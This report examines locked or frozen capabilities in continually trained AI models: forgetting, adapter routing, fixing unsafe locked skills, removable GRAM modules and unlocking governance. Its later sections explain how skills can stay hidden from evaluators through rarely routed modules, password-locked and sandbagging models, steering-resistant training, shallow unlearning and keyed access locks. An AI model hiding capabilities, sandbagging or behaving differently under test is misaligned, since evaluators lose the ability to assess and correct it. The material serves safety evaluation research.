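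How much freezing limits new learning depends on which part of the model is frozen. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) fine-tuned language models on KoAlpaca, a collection of Korean instructions. Freezing the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, cut forgetting by 8.2% to 47.8% but also reduced new learning by 16.3% to 26.3%. Freezing the attention layers instead cut forgetting by 42.7% in a model with 410 million weights and by 30.2% in one with 1.4 billion, with almost no loss of new learning.

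*Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) advises against freezing routers completely, on the grounds that this severely limits what the modules can learn. It recommends penalizing changes in the router's scores while the model moves from one task to the next. This penalty is similar to Chaudhry's lock loss and also gives no exact guarantee.

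### Frozen skills that the system cannot reach

A system can keep a skill perfectly and still fail to use it. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails* (October 2026), Qiu, Tang and colleagues used a design they call Factorized Skill Memory to separate the problem of keeping a skill from the problem of using it.

The researchers taught the language model Qwen3-8B 100 skills in five families, such as everyday tasks or work with documents. Each skill was a procedure, such as paying a bill, that the model had to fit into a structured plan. For each family, the researchers trained one adapter on 1,000 requests and then froze it permanently. A small classifier learned to predict the right family from the words in a request. It stored word statistics for each family but none of the old requests. In use, the system received only the request, chose one adapter and produced a plan. The plan counted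 as correct only if every part matched.

The researchers then compared different ways to choose among the same frozen adapters. The table gives averages over two orders of training.

| How the system chose the adapter | Right family chosen | Plans entirely correct |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers supplied the right family | 100% | 71.76% |
| Classifier trained on all past requests | 97.03% | 69.15% |
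| Classifier that kept no past requests | 93.38% | 65.95% |
| Most confident adapter | Not given | 61.43% |
| AdapterCL, which picks the adapter with the lowest perplexity | 85.15% | 60.73% |
| EPI, an earlier task identifier | 74.28% | 52.62% |

Even with perfect routing, 28% of plans were wrong, so the adapters themselves made some errors. But the drop in correct plans from 71.76% to 65.95% came entirely from routing to the wrong adapter, which a lock on the adapters could not prevent.

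Access also got worse as the system grew. When the system used the most confident adapter, accuracy on language and speech requests fell from 82.60% with two adapters to 72.06% with three, 64.71% with four and 58.82% with five. The language adapter never changed, and accuracy at the end was 83.58% when the right adapter was supplied. The system was sending some of the old adapter's requests to newer ones. Freezing every number that describes an old task therefore doesn't guarantee that its requests reach the right adapter, because each new adapter gives the system another option to choose.

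A router that learns can also forget, as GainLoRA's gates can. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes how a router updated only on new data can send old inputs to the wrong frozen specialist. Its remedy is to retrain the router on new data plus a small stored sample from each earlier setting, so the developer has to keep old data, as with EideticNet.

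Qiu and colleagues found that a model without frozen adapters can also retain a skill it fails to use when asked. After training on a new family of procedures, the model failed all 408 test requests from an older family. When they added the exact name of the required procedure to each request, the same weights produced correct plans for 69.85%. The name gives away part of the answer, but the original model scored zero with the same help, so the name alone was not enough. With a wrong name from the same family, the trained model scored only 6.86%.

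Supplying the correct name helped less as training continued. Under ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy with the name supplied fell from 77.45% to 58.82% within the first 20 training steps on the new family. Under one of the other training methods, it fell to zero. The model lost access to the skill first, and the skill itself eroded later. Freezing the adapters prevents the erosion, but preventing the loss of access requires a reliable router.

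### Zero forgetting in a system of fixed size

A lock that never gives up space must eventually stop the system from learning, unless the system can grow. Cheng (2026), in *Context Channel Capacity*, a March 2026 paper, turns this into an "impossibility triangle". A system that learns by repeatedly updating one set of weights cannot keep all three of these properties indefinitely:

- Zero forgetting: accuracy on every old task stays where it was when training on that task ended.
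- Online learning: each update uses only the current weights and the new data.
- Bounded size: the number of weights does not grow with the number of tasks.

The proof counts information. A model with $d$ weights of $b$ bits each can store at most $db$ bits. Suppose every task needs at least $R$ bits and the tasks have nothing in common. Then $K$ tasks need at least $KR$ bits, and they cannot all fit once

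$$K > \frac{db}{R}$$

A model with 1,000 16-bit weights could hold at most 160 tasks that need 100 bits each, so learning a 161st would displace part of what it had already stored.

The contradiction appears only beyond that limit, so the theorem does not show that forgetting is unavoidable below it. A model may learn many tasks before reaching the limit. Seven billion 16-bit weights hold 112 billion bits, enough in principle for more than 1,000 unrelated tasks that each need 100 million bits. Related tasks need less because they can share information.

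Cheng nevertheless cites a test on five pairs of handwritten digits as evidence that the limit already matters. Elastic weight consolidation finished with 18.9% accuracy, hardly better than the 18.7% of plain training, and Cheng says that sequential updates had exhausted the network's capacity. This explanation is hard to believe, because another system in the same test reached 98.8% with fewer than half as many weights.

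Each family of methods lacks one of the three properties. Progressive networks add weights for every task, so their size is not bounded. Replay reuses old data, so it is not online in Cheng's sense. Elastic weight consolidation allows some forgetting. The system that reached 98.8% was a hypernetwork, which generates separate weights for each task from a signal that identifies the task. Cheng credits it with all three properties, but also explains that its generator trained on all the tasks together. That is impossible when tasks arrive one after another, so the hypernetwork is not online either.

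The hypernetwork also depended on the correct task signal. With the wrong one, its accuracy fell by 97.6 points. On photographs of objects, it scored 77.7% when Cheng supplied the task, but 54.4% when it had to infer the task from average properties of the images. A different method raised its accuracy to 77.0%, but needed correctly labelled examples at the time of use.

Cheng's second theorem, about these task signals, is less convincing. It implies that a method without a task signal must forget as much as possible, whatever its training algorithm. But in Cheng's own table, Learning without Forgetting, a method with no task signal, forgot 54.8%, compared with 97.1% for plain training.

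A system built from adapters can make room for new skills by adding more adapters, which at first increases its size only slightly. Each adapter in Factorized Skill Memory adds about 15 million weights to a base of 8.2 billion, so the adapters would match the base in size only after about 535 families. But routing accuracy had already fallen from 100% to about 93% by the fifth family, so such a system may have trouble selecting the right skills long before it runs out of room to store them.

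### What a perfect lock leaves open

If a developer closes every gap in the lock, so that an old input always takes the same route through the same weights, the lock preserves bad answers along with good ones. A jailbreak that works once on a locked skill will then keep working until something outside the lock stops it.

New skills can also send a locked skill inputs it never received in testing, as in CERRE's hospital example, where updated risk scores fed into unchanged systems. If a new skill starts passing children's weights to a locked dose calculator that evaluators checked only for adults, the calculator will return the same dose it would have returned before, but nobody knows whether that dose is safe.

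The guarantee also covers the input only as a whole. It no longer applies if the developer's standing instructions, stored notes or search tool results change, even if the user's request stays the same.

A new tool can also change the effect of the same output. If a locked model mistakenly writes a command that deletes files, a person may notice before running it. Once the developer connects the model to a tool that runs commands automatically, the same command runs without that check.

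## What happens when a locked capability has to change

A locked capability stays the same while the software and people around it change. Its developer may need to change it because it is out of date or has turned out to be unsafe.

### A coding skill for an old library

Suppose a developer trains a model to write Python code with PyTorch, a popular library of ready-made functions, and then locks that skill. The model calculates the length of a vector with the function torch.norm. PyTorch's maintainers later deprecate torch.norm, meaning they advise against using it and may remove it, and recommend torch.linalg.norm instead. The developer can leave the locked skill as it is, add a newer skill and route requests to it, or unlock the old skill and retrain it.

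Leaving a locked capability unchanged does little harm at first, because a deprecated function such as torch.norm usually keeps working for a while. Human programmers are slow to switch too. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that only 22% of uses of deprecated functions ever move to the replacement. But once the maintainers remove torch.norm, code that depends on it will stop running.

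The developer could put the new documentation in the prompt, but models don't follow it reliably. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models information about 270 changes to Python libraries, all more recent than the models' training data. With only a short description of each change, 74.64% of the programs they wrote made some use of it, and 42.55% of those ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Asking the models to reason first or check their own work raised the rate by about 11%.

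Outdated knowledge explains only some of these failures. Among the programs that did not adopt the change, 16.4% used the old function and 42.1% left out the required one. Also, 97 of the 270 changes introduced new functions, so the models had no old version to use. The models included GPT-4o-mini and CodeLlama, which are old as of late 2026, so current models may do better.

Another program could correct the model's output. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (Liu, He et al., 2026) describes ReplaceAPI, a tool that scans generated code for deprecated functions. When it finds one, it discards the code from that point on, inserts the replacement and has the model continue. This leaves the lock unchanged, but it adds delay, and somebody has to keep the list of replacements current.

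### Routing requests to a newer skill

The developer could instead train a new adapter on the current version of PyTorch and route requests to it. However, a user who wants the distance between two points types the same request whichever version they have installed. Chaudhry's system would probably assign that request a coordinate inside the old committed region, where the lock loss preserves the old choice of adapters. The user would then get outdated code even though the lock was working as designed.

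A rule outside the model could solve this. Many software projects have a file listing the version of each library they use, so a program could read the file and choose the matching adapter. The developer could then keep serving people whose projects still need the old version, but would need an extra adapter for each major version and would have to maintain the rule.

### Unlocking and retraining

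A developer who unlocks the skill can edit the model to write the recommended replacement wherever it used to write the old function. Liu and colleagues consider this too narrow, because a piece of code often has several reasonable continuations. In one of their examples, a model completed the same program five times, using torch.norm once, torch.linalg.norm once, and other functions three times. They prefer unlearning, which makes the old function less likely without specifying a replacement. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) argues that suppressing the old function often leads to mismatched or incomplete code, and its method also trains the model to use the replacement.

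Liu and colleagues compared eight unlearning methods on three small coding models. Some methods strongly suppressed the use of deprecated functions but made the models worse at writing other code, while others did less damage but left more of the old behaviour. The best compromise was Gradient Difference, which trains the model away from examples it should forget while training it on examples it should keep.

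Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were much harder to remove than those deprecated earlier, presumably because the model had seen less code using the replacements. Any locked skill that later goes out of date will have this problem.

Retraining a locked skill can also disturb newer skills. In a progressive network, for example, new columns use signals from older ones. If the developer changes an old column, every newer column that depends on it receives different inputs and has to be tested again. The longer a skill has been locked, the more of the system may depend on it.

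In the PyTorch example, routing by version seems best while people still use both versions. Once nobody needs the old one, the developer could retrain the skill or retire it.

### When protecting old knowledge slows learning

Whether old knowledge is worth protecting depends on how quickly the subject changes. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained three-billion-weight models on web pages from 2013 to 2024, one month at a time. Some runs used only the new month's pages, while others also replayed pages from earlier months.

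The table shows how well the models predicted library documentation from their own period, compared with a model trained from scratch on data up to July 2024. The scores are differences in log-perplexity, so lower is better.

| Training material each month | PyTorch documentation | NumPy documentation |
|---|---|---|
| New pages only | −0.002 | 0.070 |
| Half new, half old | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Equal shares from every month so far | 0.119 | 0.038 |

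Training on equal shares of old and new pages, rather than only new ones, raised perplexity by about 13% for PyTorch and lowered it by about 3% for NumPy, an older library for numerical work. PyTorch did worse partly because it first appeared in 2016, so many of the replayed pages were written before it existed. Replay is not a lock, but the result suggests that developers should be more willing to lock stable skills, such as arithmetic, than skills tied to fast-changing software.

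### Loss of plasticity

Retraining a locked skill also assumes that its weights can still learn, but long training can reduce their plasticity.

Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on a repeating series of Atari games, with 20 million frames per visit. The agent did worse on most games with each visit, and sometimes stopped improving altogether. Forgetting alone would not explain this, because an agent that forgot everything between visits but could still learn normally would reach the same score each time. On later visits to one game, training changed the weights less and less even though the errors remained large, and fewer neurons were active. When the researchers varied the rules within a game instead of switching games, they found clear evidence of lost learning ability in only one of three games.

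Research up to 2024 found that larger networks resisted the problem for longer, but most of it used small networks and artificial tasks. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, tested language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary. They trained each model on eight languages in rotation, switching every five billion tokens. After each full cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly its errors fell, and discarded the copy.

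At first, learning other languages helped most of the models with Vietnamese. Eventually, every model began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently. The decline started after the first cycle in the two smallest models and after the seventh in a model with 83 million weights. The researchers fitted this formula to the results:

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \times P^{0.8269}$$

$P$ is the number of weights, and $T$ is the number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the number of weights increases $T$ by only about 77%. The formula predicts that the decline will begin after 1.8 trillion tokens in a model with one billion weights and after about 9 trillion in one with seven billion.

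These predictions fit an earlier study of long training runs, but they extend the formula to models far larger than those tested. The effect was fairly small, and none of the internal changes the researchers measured fully explained it. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on all eight languages mixed, so sudden changes of task cannot be the only cause.

None of these networks had a lock, so locks did not cause the decline. A frozen part does not deteriorate while nobody trains it, and a new adapter starts with fresh weights. In-Cell Learning, which keeps training the same weights within fixed limits, lost about half its ability to learn over six batches. But a lock could prevent one possible remedy, resetting rarely active neurons. Resetting them in a locked part could destroy a skill that people seldom use but still need.

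### When the locked part is unsafe

Suppose testers find that a locked coding skill writes database queries that let an attacker insert commands. The lock resists training meant to fix this security flaw, because correcting the skill changes the protected behaviour, just as forgetting it would.

The one-weight model, with its certified range of 0.8 to 1.2, shows how the two goals can conflict. Suppose the model turns out to be safe only if the weight is 0.7 or less. No update can satisfy both requirements, because the certified range starts at 0.8. If safety training moves the weight to 0.7, projection moves it back to 0.8.

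A lock that uses a penalty would make the failure harder to notice. Suppose training minimises

$$5(w-1)^2 + (w-0.7)^2$$

so that keeping the old weight counts five times as much as the safety fix. The weight settles at 0.95. The loss on the safety examples falls from 0.09 to about 0.06, which looks like progress, but the model is still unsafe.

The developer could accept an error of 0.3 on the old task instead of 0.2. The weight could then be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3, and 0.7 would meet both requirements. Adding weights would help only if the system could distinguish the unsafe inputs from those the old skill has to handle.

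### Safe continual reinforcement learning

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied this conflict in three simulated robots. A two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant" had to run as far as possible without exceeding a speed limit, while the researchers repeatedly removed and restored some of their legs. A robot arm had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug, and then repeat all three tasks.

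The table gives results for six of the eight algorithms. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of the improvement made during training. The cheetah's safety cost is the number of steps it spent above the speed limit, and the arm's is the mug's total tilt in degrees.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
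|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard method | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
| CPO, with safety limits | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID, with safety limits | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 0.221 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.510 | 126,259 |

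No method did well on every measure. Safe EWC, which combines elastic weight consolidation with a penalty for unsafe actions, had the best balance of safety and retention on the cheetah, although it earned about a fifth less reward than PPO. On the arm, it was much safer than most other methods but completed only 14% of the tasks. On the ant, it had the lowest safety cost, at 312, compared with 11,062 for elastic weight consolidation alone. Few methods forgot much on the ant, because most were still improving near the end of training.

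A system can also forget a safety rule that has not changed. Under CPO, the arm began tipping the mug more often when it switched from the tap task to the button task, and again when the button task returned.

Cost-Fisher EWC tested an idea similar to selective unlocking by giving less protection to weights associated with unsafe actions, so that later training could change them more easily. Safety barely improved, because nothing in the training rewarded safer behaviour. Correcting a flaw therefore requires a suitable training signal as well as reduced protection.

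These experiments have limits. The researchers ran each method only five times, and results varied widely. They told the algorithms when the task changed, and they aimed to reduce safety violations rather than rule them out. The setup built in some conflict between reward and safety, since a robot rewarded for running far can get more reward by breaking the speed limit. The study did not test a hard lock, but elastic weight consolidation alone already did little for safety.

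### Four ways to fix a locked flaw

The developer of the coding model with the database flaw has four main options.

| Fix | Does the flaw remain in the model? | Effect on the useful skill | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an outer filter | Yes | Small, unless it blocks good code | It can miss new forms of the flaw, and anyone running the model without it is unprotected |
| Add a new module that takes priority | Yes | Small | The router can still choose the old part |
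| Unlock, retrain and retest | Possibly in part | May get worse | The old test results no longer apply |
| Delete the part | No, if the flaw exists only there | Lost | Other skills that use the part may fail |

A filter is usually the fastest option, and it could check every query before the database runs it. A new module could write safer queries, but only for the requests that reach it. As many as 66 of every 1,000 database requests could still go to the flawed skill if the router had the same error rate as the one Qiu and colleagues built without storing old requests. The developer could send every doubtful request to the new module, but some of those requests might be for work it does badly.

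Only retraining can correct the skill itself. A sensible plan is to install a filter at once, then unlock and retrain the skill while the filter is running. If the flaw is severe and people can manage without the skill, the developer should switch it off until the new version passes its tests. The developer should not delay fixing behaviour known to be dangerous, even after promising to preserve old behaviour.

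### Why removing a lock does not erase a skill

Chaudhry suggests that removing a capability's region from the lock loss is a simpler way to undo it, one that "effectively rolls back that capability". But this changes only the objective for future training, not the router, the adapters or any other weight, so the model will give the same answers immediately afterwards. In the one-weight model, deleting the penalty $5(w-1)^2$ leaves the weight at 1 until further training moves it.

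Further training may not erase the skill either. In Chaudhry's test without the lock loss, training on a new task raised perplexity on the first task from 4.35 to about 5.68, still well below the original Mistral model's 8.92. The system therefore kept about 70% of its improvement on the first task.

As in ordinary software, a developer could roll the system back by restoring an earlier saved copy of the adapters, the router and the network that assigns coordinates. Deleting only the adapters that a skill used would be riskier, because other skills may share them. Removing the lock helps if the developer wants to retrain the skill, but it does not protect against a dangerous capability.

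### GRAM and removable modules

A developer who may later need to remove a capability can plan for this during the original training. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) introduced a method for this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which researchers at AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic. GRAM is meant for dual-use knowledge, such as knowledge of viruses, which can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon.

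GRAM adds a small module for each dual-use subject to every layer of a language model. The output of this part of a layer is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + m_2E_2(h_{\text{in}}) + \dots + m_NE_N(h_{\text{in}})$$

$E_1$ is the core, which is always on. $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and each switch $m_i$ is 1 when its module is on and 0 when it is off.

The training data is labeled by subject. When the program trains on a batch of virology papers, it turns on the core and the virology module. It always updates the module but only sometimes updates the core, with a probability of 0.5 in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this and describes the general weights as temporarily frozen. On general text, the program always updates the core and occasionally turns on and updates a random module, so that the core learns to work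 with or without the modules.

After training, the developer can switch any module off. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible combinations.

The researchers first tested GRAM on children's stories about 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. They compared it with models trained on filtered data, with adapters added to a filtered model, and with MaxEnt, a method that tries to remove knowledge after training. Each score is how far through training an ordinary model was when it predicted the text as well as the tested model. The last column gives the results of trying to restore the removed topics with a little extra training.

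| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Predicting a story about aliens depends largely on general English, which the core still has, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that 77% of the knowledge survived. The filtered models, which never saw the removed topics, are a more useful comparison. GRAM was close to them before and after the extra training, but that training almost completely reversed MaxEnt's removal.

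The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again performed about as well as filtering, and so did adapters on a filtered model. But GRAM's modules worked better together than adapters did, and GRAM handled missing labels better. When half the training data had no labels, its score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. In tests on models from 50 million to five billion weights, removal was more effective in larger models, although the researchers ran the largest ones only once.

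GRAM has important limits:

- The developer has to choose the subjects before training, so GRAM cannot remove a flaw that nobody anticipated.
- Some dangerous knowledge may be too closely connected to useful knowledge to separate.
- In the main experiment, the simulated attacker had only about 1.3% as much text on each subject as the original training. Roland and colleagues expect more material to restore some of the capability, even in a filtered model.
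- The researchers measured text prediction, not performance on real tasks, and do not know how later safety training would affect the modules.
- Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models and is not sure it ever will.

GRAM is also not a continual learning method, because all of its training data is available from the start. On LessWrong, someone asked Roland and colleagues whether GRAM would still help once models could learn or work out the missing knowledge themselves. A reply argued that it would, because a model would need more computation to recover the knowledge and the developer could monitor what a closed model reads. That defence is weaker for a model anyone can download, because the developer cannot see how people use it.

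GRAM suggests a compromise in which a developer could lock a module against later training but keep the ability to switch it off. The old test results would still apply whenever the module was on, and the developer could stop using it without retraining the whole model.

### Who should be able to unlock a capability

Roland and colleagues base access to dual-use modules on "least privilege", a security principle under which people and programs get only the permissions they need. The same principle suggests that developers should use separate permissions for switching a module off, editing it and switching it on.

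An operator on duty should be able to switch off a faulty skill immediately and explain the decision later. But switching off a part that supports safety behaviour, such as refusals, should need the same approval as an edit. One team could propose an edit and a separate team could test and approve it, because a team trying to add a new skill has a reason to see the lock as an obstacle. Before anyone switches on a dual-use module, someone should check who will use it and why.

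A system that learns from its users should have none of these powers, because CodeBot's users could otherwise weaken its protections through ordinary feedback. Where regulation applies, the developer could describe in advance the conditions for unlocking. The FDA's change plans and the EU's AI Act allow this for other planned changes. These controls work only while the developer controls the weights.

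Every unlocking should leave a record that lets someone outside the team reconstruct what happened. For the database flaw, it might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Part unlocked | The database adapter, with a digital fingerprint from before and after the change |
| Reason | The prompts that produced unsafe queries |
| People responsible | Who requested, approved and tested the change |
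| Training | The data and settings used |
| Guarantees withdrawn | The earlier coding test results and any certified range |
| New tests | Results for the flaw, the old skill and every other skill that uses the adapter |
| Recovery plan | Where the old copy is and who may restore it |
| Current status | Locked again, still open or deleted |

If the developer deletes a dangerous capability, it should also record any remaining copies and how much retraining restored the capability in tests. Some of this information could help an attacker, so the developer may need to give regulators and auditors the full record and publish a shorter version.

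## Can locked capabilities stay hidden from evaluators?

An operator can unlock, switch off or delete a capability only if somebody knows it exists. Evaluators find out what a model can do mainly by giving it tasks. They also use elicitation, which means trying to bring out capabilities the model does not show by default. A lock could unintentionally make both methods less informative.

### Modules that tests rarely reach

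Suppose CodeBot stores what it learns in separate modules, locks each one when it is finished, and uses a router to choose among them. A few security researchers teach it to find flaws in an unusual kind of factory controller. The router sends one in 10,000 requests to the resulting module.

If random test prompts and user requests each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of running the module, the chance that a test of 1,000 prompts runs it at least once is $1-0.9999^{1000}$, or about 10%. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of running it at least once. A service with a million requests a day would run it about 100 times a day.

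A single call to the module may not expose the skill either. If the skill shows in only 1 in 20 of the module's answers, 1,000 prompts would have a 0.5% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance would take about 600,000 prompts.

Tests can miss rare skills in an ordinary network too, but later training may weaken those skills. This is unreliable, since a model that seems to have forgotten a skill may only have stopped using it, as in the spurious forgetting that Zheng and colleagues described. A lock prevents any weakening, so the skill is as strong after 100 updates as on the day the developer locked it, whether or not anyone has used it since.

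An update can also hide a skill that evaluators could once see. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, requests went to newer adapters instead of older ones, even though the older ones had not changed. Evaluators who retested such a system might conclude that it had become less dangerous. A later change to the router could then restore the skill at full strength, without any training on dangerous material that a monitor could notice.

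Test prompts may reach a module less often than real requests do, because routers sort inputs by similarity and test prompts often resemble each other more than they resemble what users type. Researchers already worry that models detect tests and behave better during them. A router could create a similar gap between tests and ordinary use even if the model could not distinguish the two.

### Skills that appear only under a condition

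The clearest evidence that a model can have a skill without showing it comes from models that researchers deliberately built that way. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on typical inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do the task well. The prompt must not supply the skill, so asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but giving it a dictionary is not. A capability that a model possesses but does not exhibit is hidden from anyone who does not know a prompt that works.

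The researchers fine-tuned models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. The tasks included coding, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to recover the skill without the password. On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the skill, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples. Unlocking one skill could also unlock others, even some with different passwords. When the researchers had no good examples but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable if a hidden skill exceeds what human demonstrators can do, because nobody could then write good examples.

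Other training methods hide skills more thoroughly. In 2025, Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden skills, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, could not. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a new form of steering that matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. It recovered nothing from "circuit-broken" models, which divert their internal signals every time they run. In the 2025 study, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model, which was tested on a coding task.

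*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of evaluation, explains why fine-tuning can reveal locked capabilities that prompts miss. If a locked model behaves like a weak one on every prompt evaluators try, they cannot tell the two apart from the results. Fine-tuning changes the model, so it can expose a skill that no test of the unchanged model would reveal.

Another approach is to look inside the model for signs of underperformance. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026), Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues gave four language models the same 400 general-knowledge questions with two different prompts. One told the model to answer correctly, and the other gave it an incentive to answer wrongly. The researchers measured how closely the signals of different attention heads, the parts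 that relate words to each other, varied together.

When the models underperformed, heads that normally formed a group varied together less, in all four models and under each of four ways of grouping the heads. Switching off the heads that had changed most recovered more of the suppressed performance than switching off the same number at random, and lowered accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points. However, this method requires comparing honest answers with suppressed ones to choose the heads, and evaluators looking for an unknown skill may have no honest answers to compare.

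All these methods could work less well on a locked module. In a password-locked model, the weights behind the hidden skill help process every prompt, so fine-tuning and steering can affect them. A module that the router does not choose computes nothing, so evaluators have no internal signals from it to examine. Fine-tuning does not change it either, because training changes only the parts that helped produce an answer. If the lock also freezes the router, fine-tuning cannot redirect requests to the module. Evaluators might instead teach the active parts a weaker version of the skill and mistake that for the system's full ability.

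### Knowledge that survives unlearning

Developers sometimes try to remove knowledge from a finished model by unlearning. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how well this works. They taught a model with three billion weights about 200 invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors.

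Most of the methods seemed to succeed on ordinary questions. The researchers measured this with a score called forget quality, which is near 1 if the model behaves like one that never learned the facts. They then had a second language model reword the 40 questions about the two authors in eight styles and revise any attempt that failed. A third model judged how much of the correct answer each response revealed.

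| Unlearning method | Forget quality on ordinary questions | Responses judged to reveal the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The method with the highest figure, 84.3%, also did worst on ordinary questions. SimNPO is more striking because it had an almost perfect score but still appeared to reveal about three-quarters of the answers.

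These percentages may be too high. A person checked ten responses, seven of which the judge had counted as revealing the answer, and agreed with the judge on only five of those seven. In one of the other two, the model described an author's parents as an architect and a journalist, when the correct answer was a florist and a game developer. Gupta and colleagues also do not report how often the judge would flag responses from a model that had never learned the facts, which would show how much of the result came from guesses and judging errors. But some responses reproduced whole sentences of the training data, so at least some of the knowledge survived.

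How evaluators ask a question greatly affects whether a model reveals the answer. When the researchers translated the original questions into seven other languages without otherwise rewording them, only 33 of 1,116 responses revealed an answer, although they measured leakage differently. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones. For example, a tester might ask which river runs through an author's birthplace instead of asking where the author was born.

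In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined the internals of public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

According to a Chinese news report on this work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), some of the models scored close to 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions, no better than guessing. The researchers then removed the option letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the answers themselves. Of 23 models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the suppressed answers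 back in first place.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that unlearning may suppress knowledge more than remove it. The researchers calculated an adjustment to the model's internal signals using only authors the model was meant to remember. The adjustment still recovered many of the facts about authors it was meant to forget.

Training can only work around a locked module, for example by teaching the router to avoid it, so everything the module learned stays inside. Evaluators of a write-once system would therefore know that unlearning had removed nothing from the module unless somebody had unlocked it, whereas in an ordinary model they have to investigate whether unlearning removed anything.

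None of these experiments used a write-once system. The idea that a lock could keep a dangerous skill hidden through years of updates is inferred from them and from Qiu and colleagues' work on frozen adapters. Researchers could test it directly and fairly easily by putting a harmless skill in a locked module that few inputs reach, training the system on further tasks, and asking evaluators who know nothing about the skill to find it. Repeating the test with an ordinary network would show how much the lock helped hide the skill.

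### Locks that need a key

An access lock, unlike a write-once lock, restricts who can use a model, usually so that a stolen copy is useless. Older access locks tend to fail when the owner retrains the model, because the new weights no longer depend on the old key.

*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes AdaLoc, a system designed to survive such updates. It ranks a network's neurons by the total size of their weights and makes the top 5% the key. The owner keeps the key in protected hardware, so anyone who copies the rest of the model gets a network without its most influential parts. Later retraining changes only the weights in the key, so the other 95% of the neurons remain useless alone.

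The researchers created locks for an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, then retrained it to recognise 100 kinds of object. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Access lock | Accuracy with the key | Accuracy without the key |
|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 87.35% | 87.01% |
| NNSplitter | 87.35% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 87.35% | 76.26% |
| AdaLoc | 88.88% | 1.02% |

AdaLoc is almost the opposite of a write-once lock, because the owner can rewrite the valuable part as often as they like. But a developer could combine the two by locking a finished module against training and withholding some of its weights.

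Evaluators who receive an AdaLoc-locked model without the key have no more access than a thief would. They would measure an accuracy of about 1% and learn almost nothing about what the owner can do with the model. A password-locked model still contains all the weights that elicitation needs, but an AdaLoc file lacks the original key values, so evaluators would have to relearn them.

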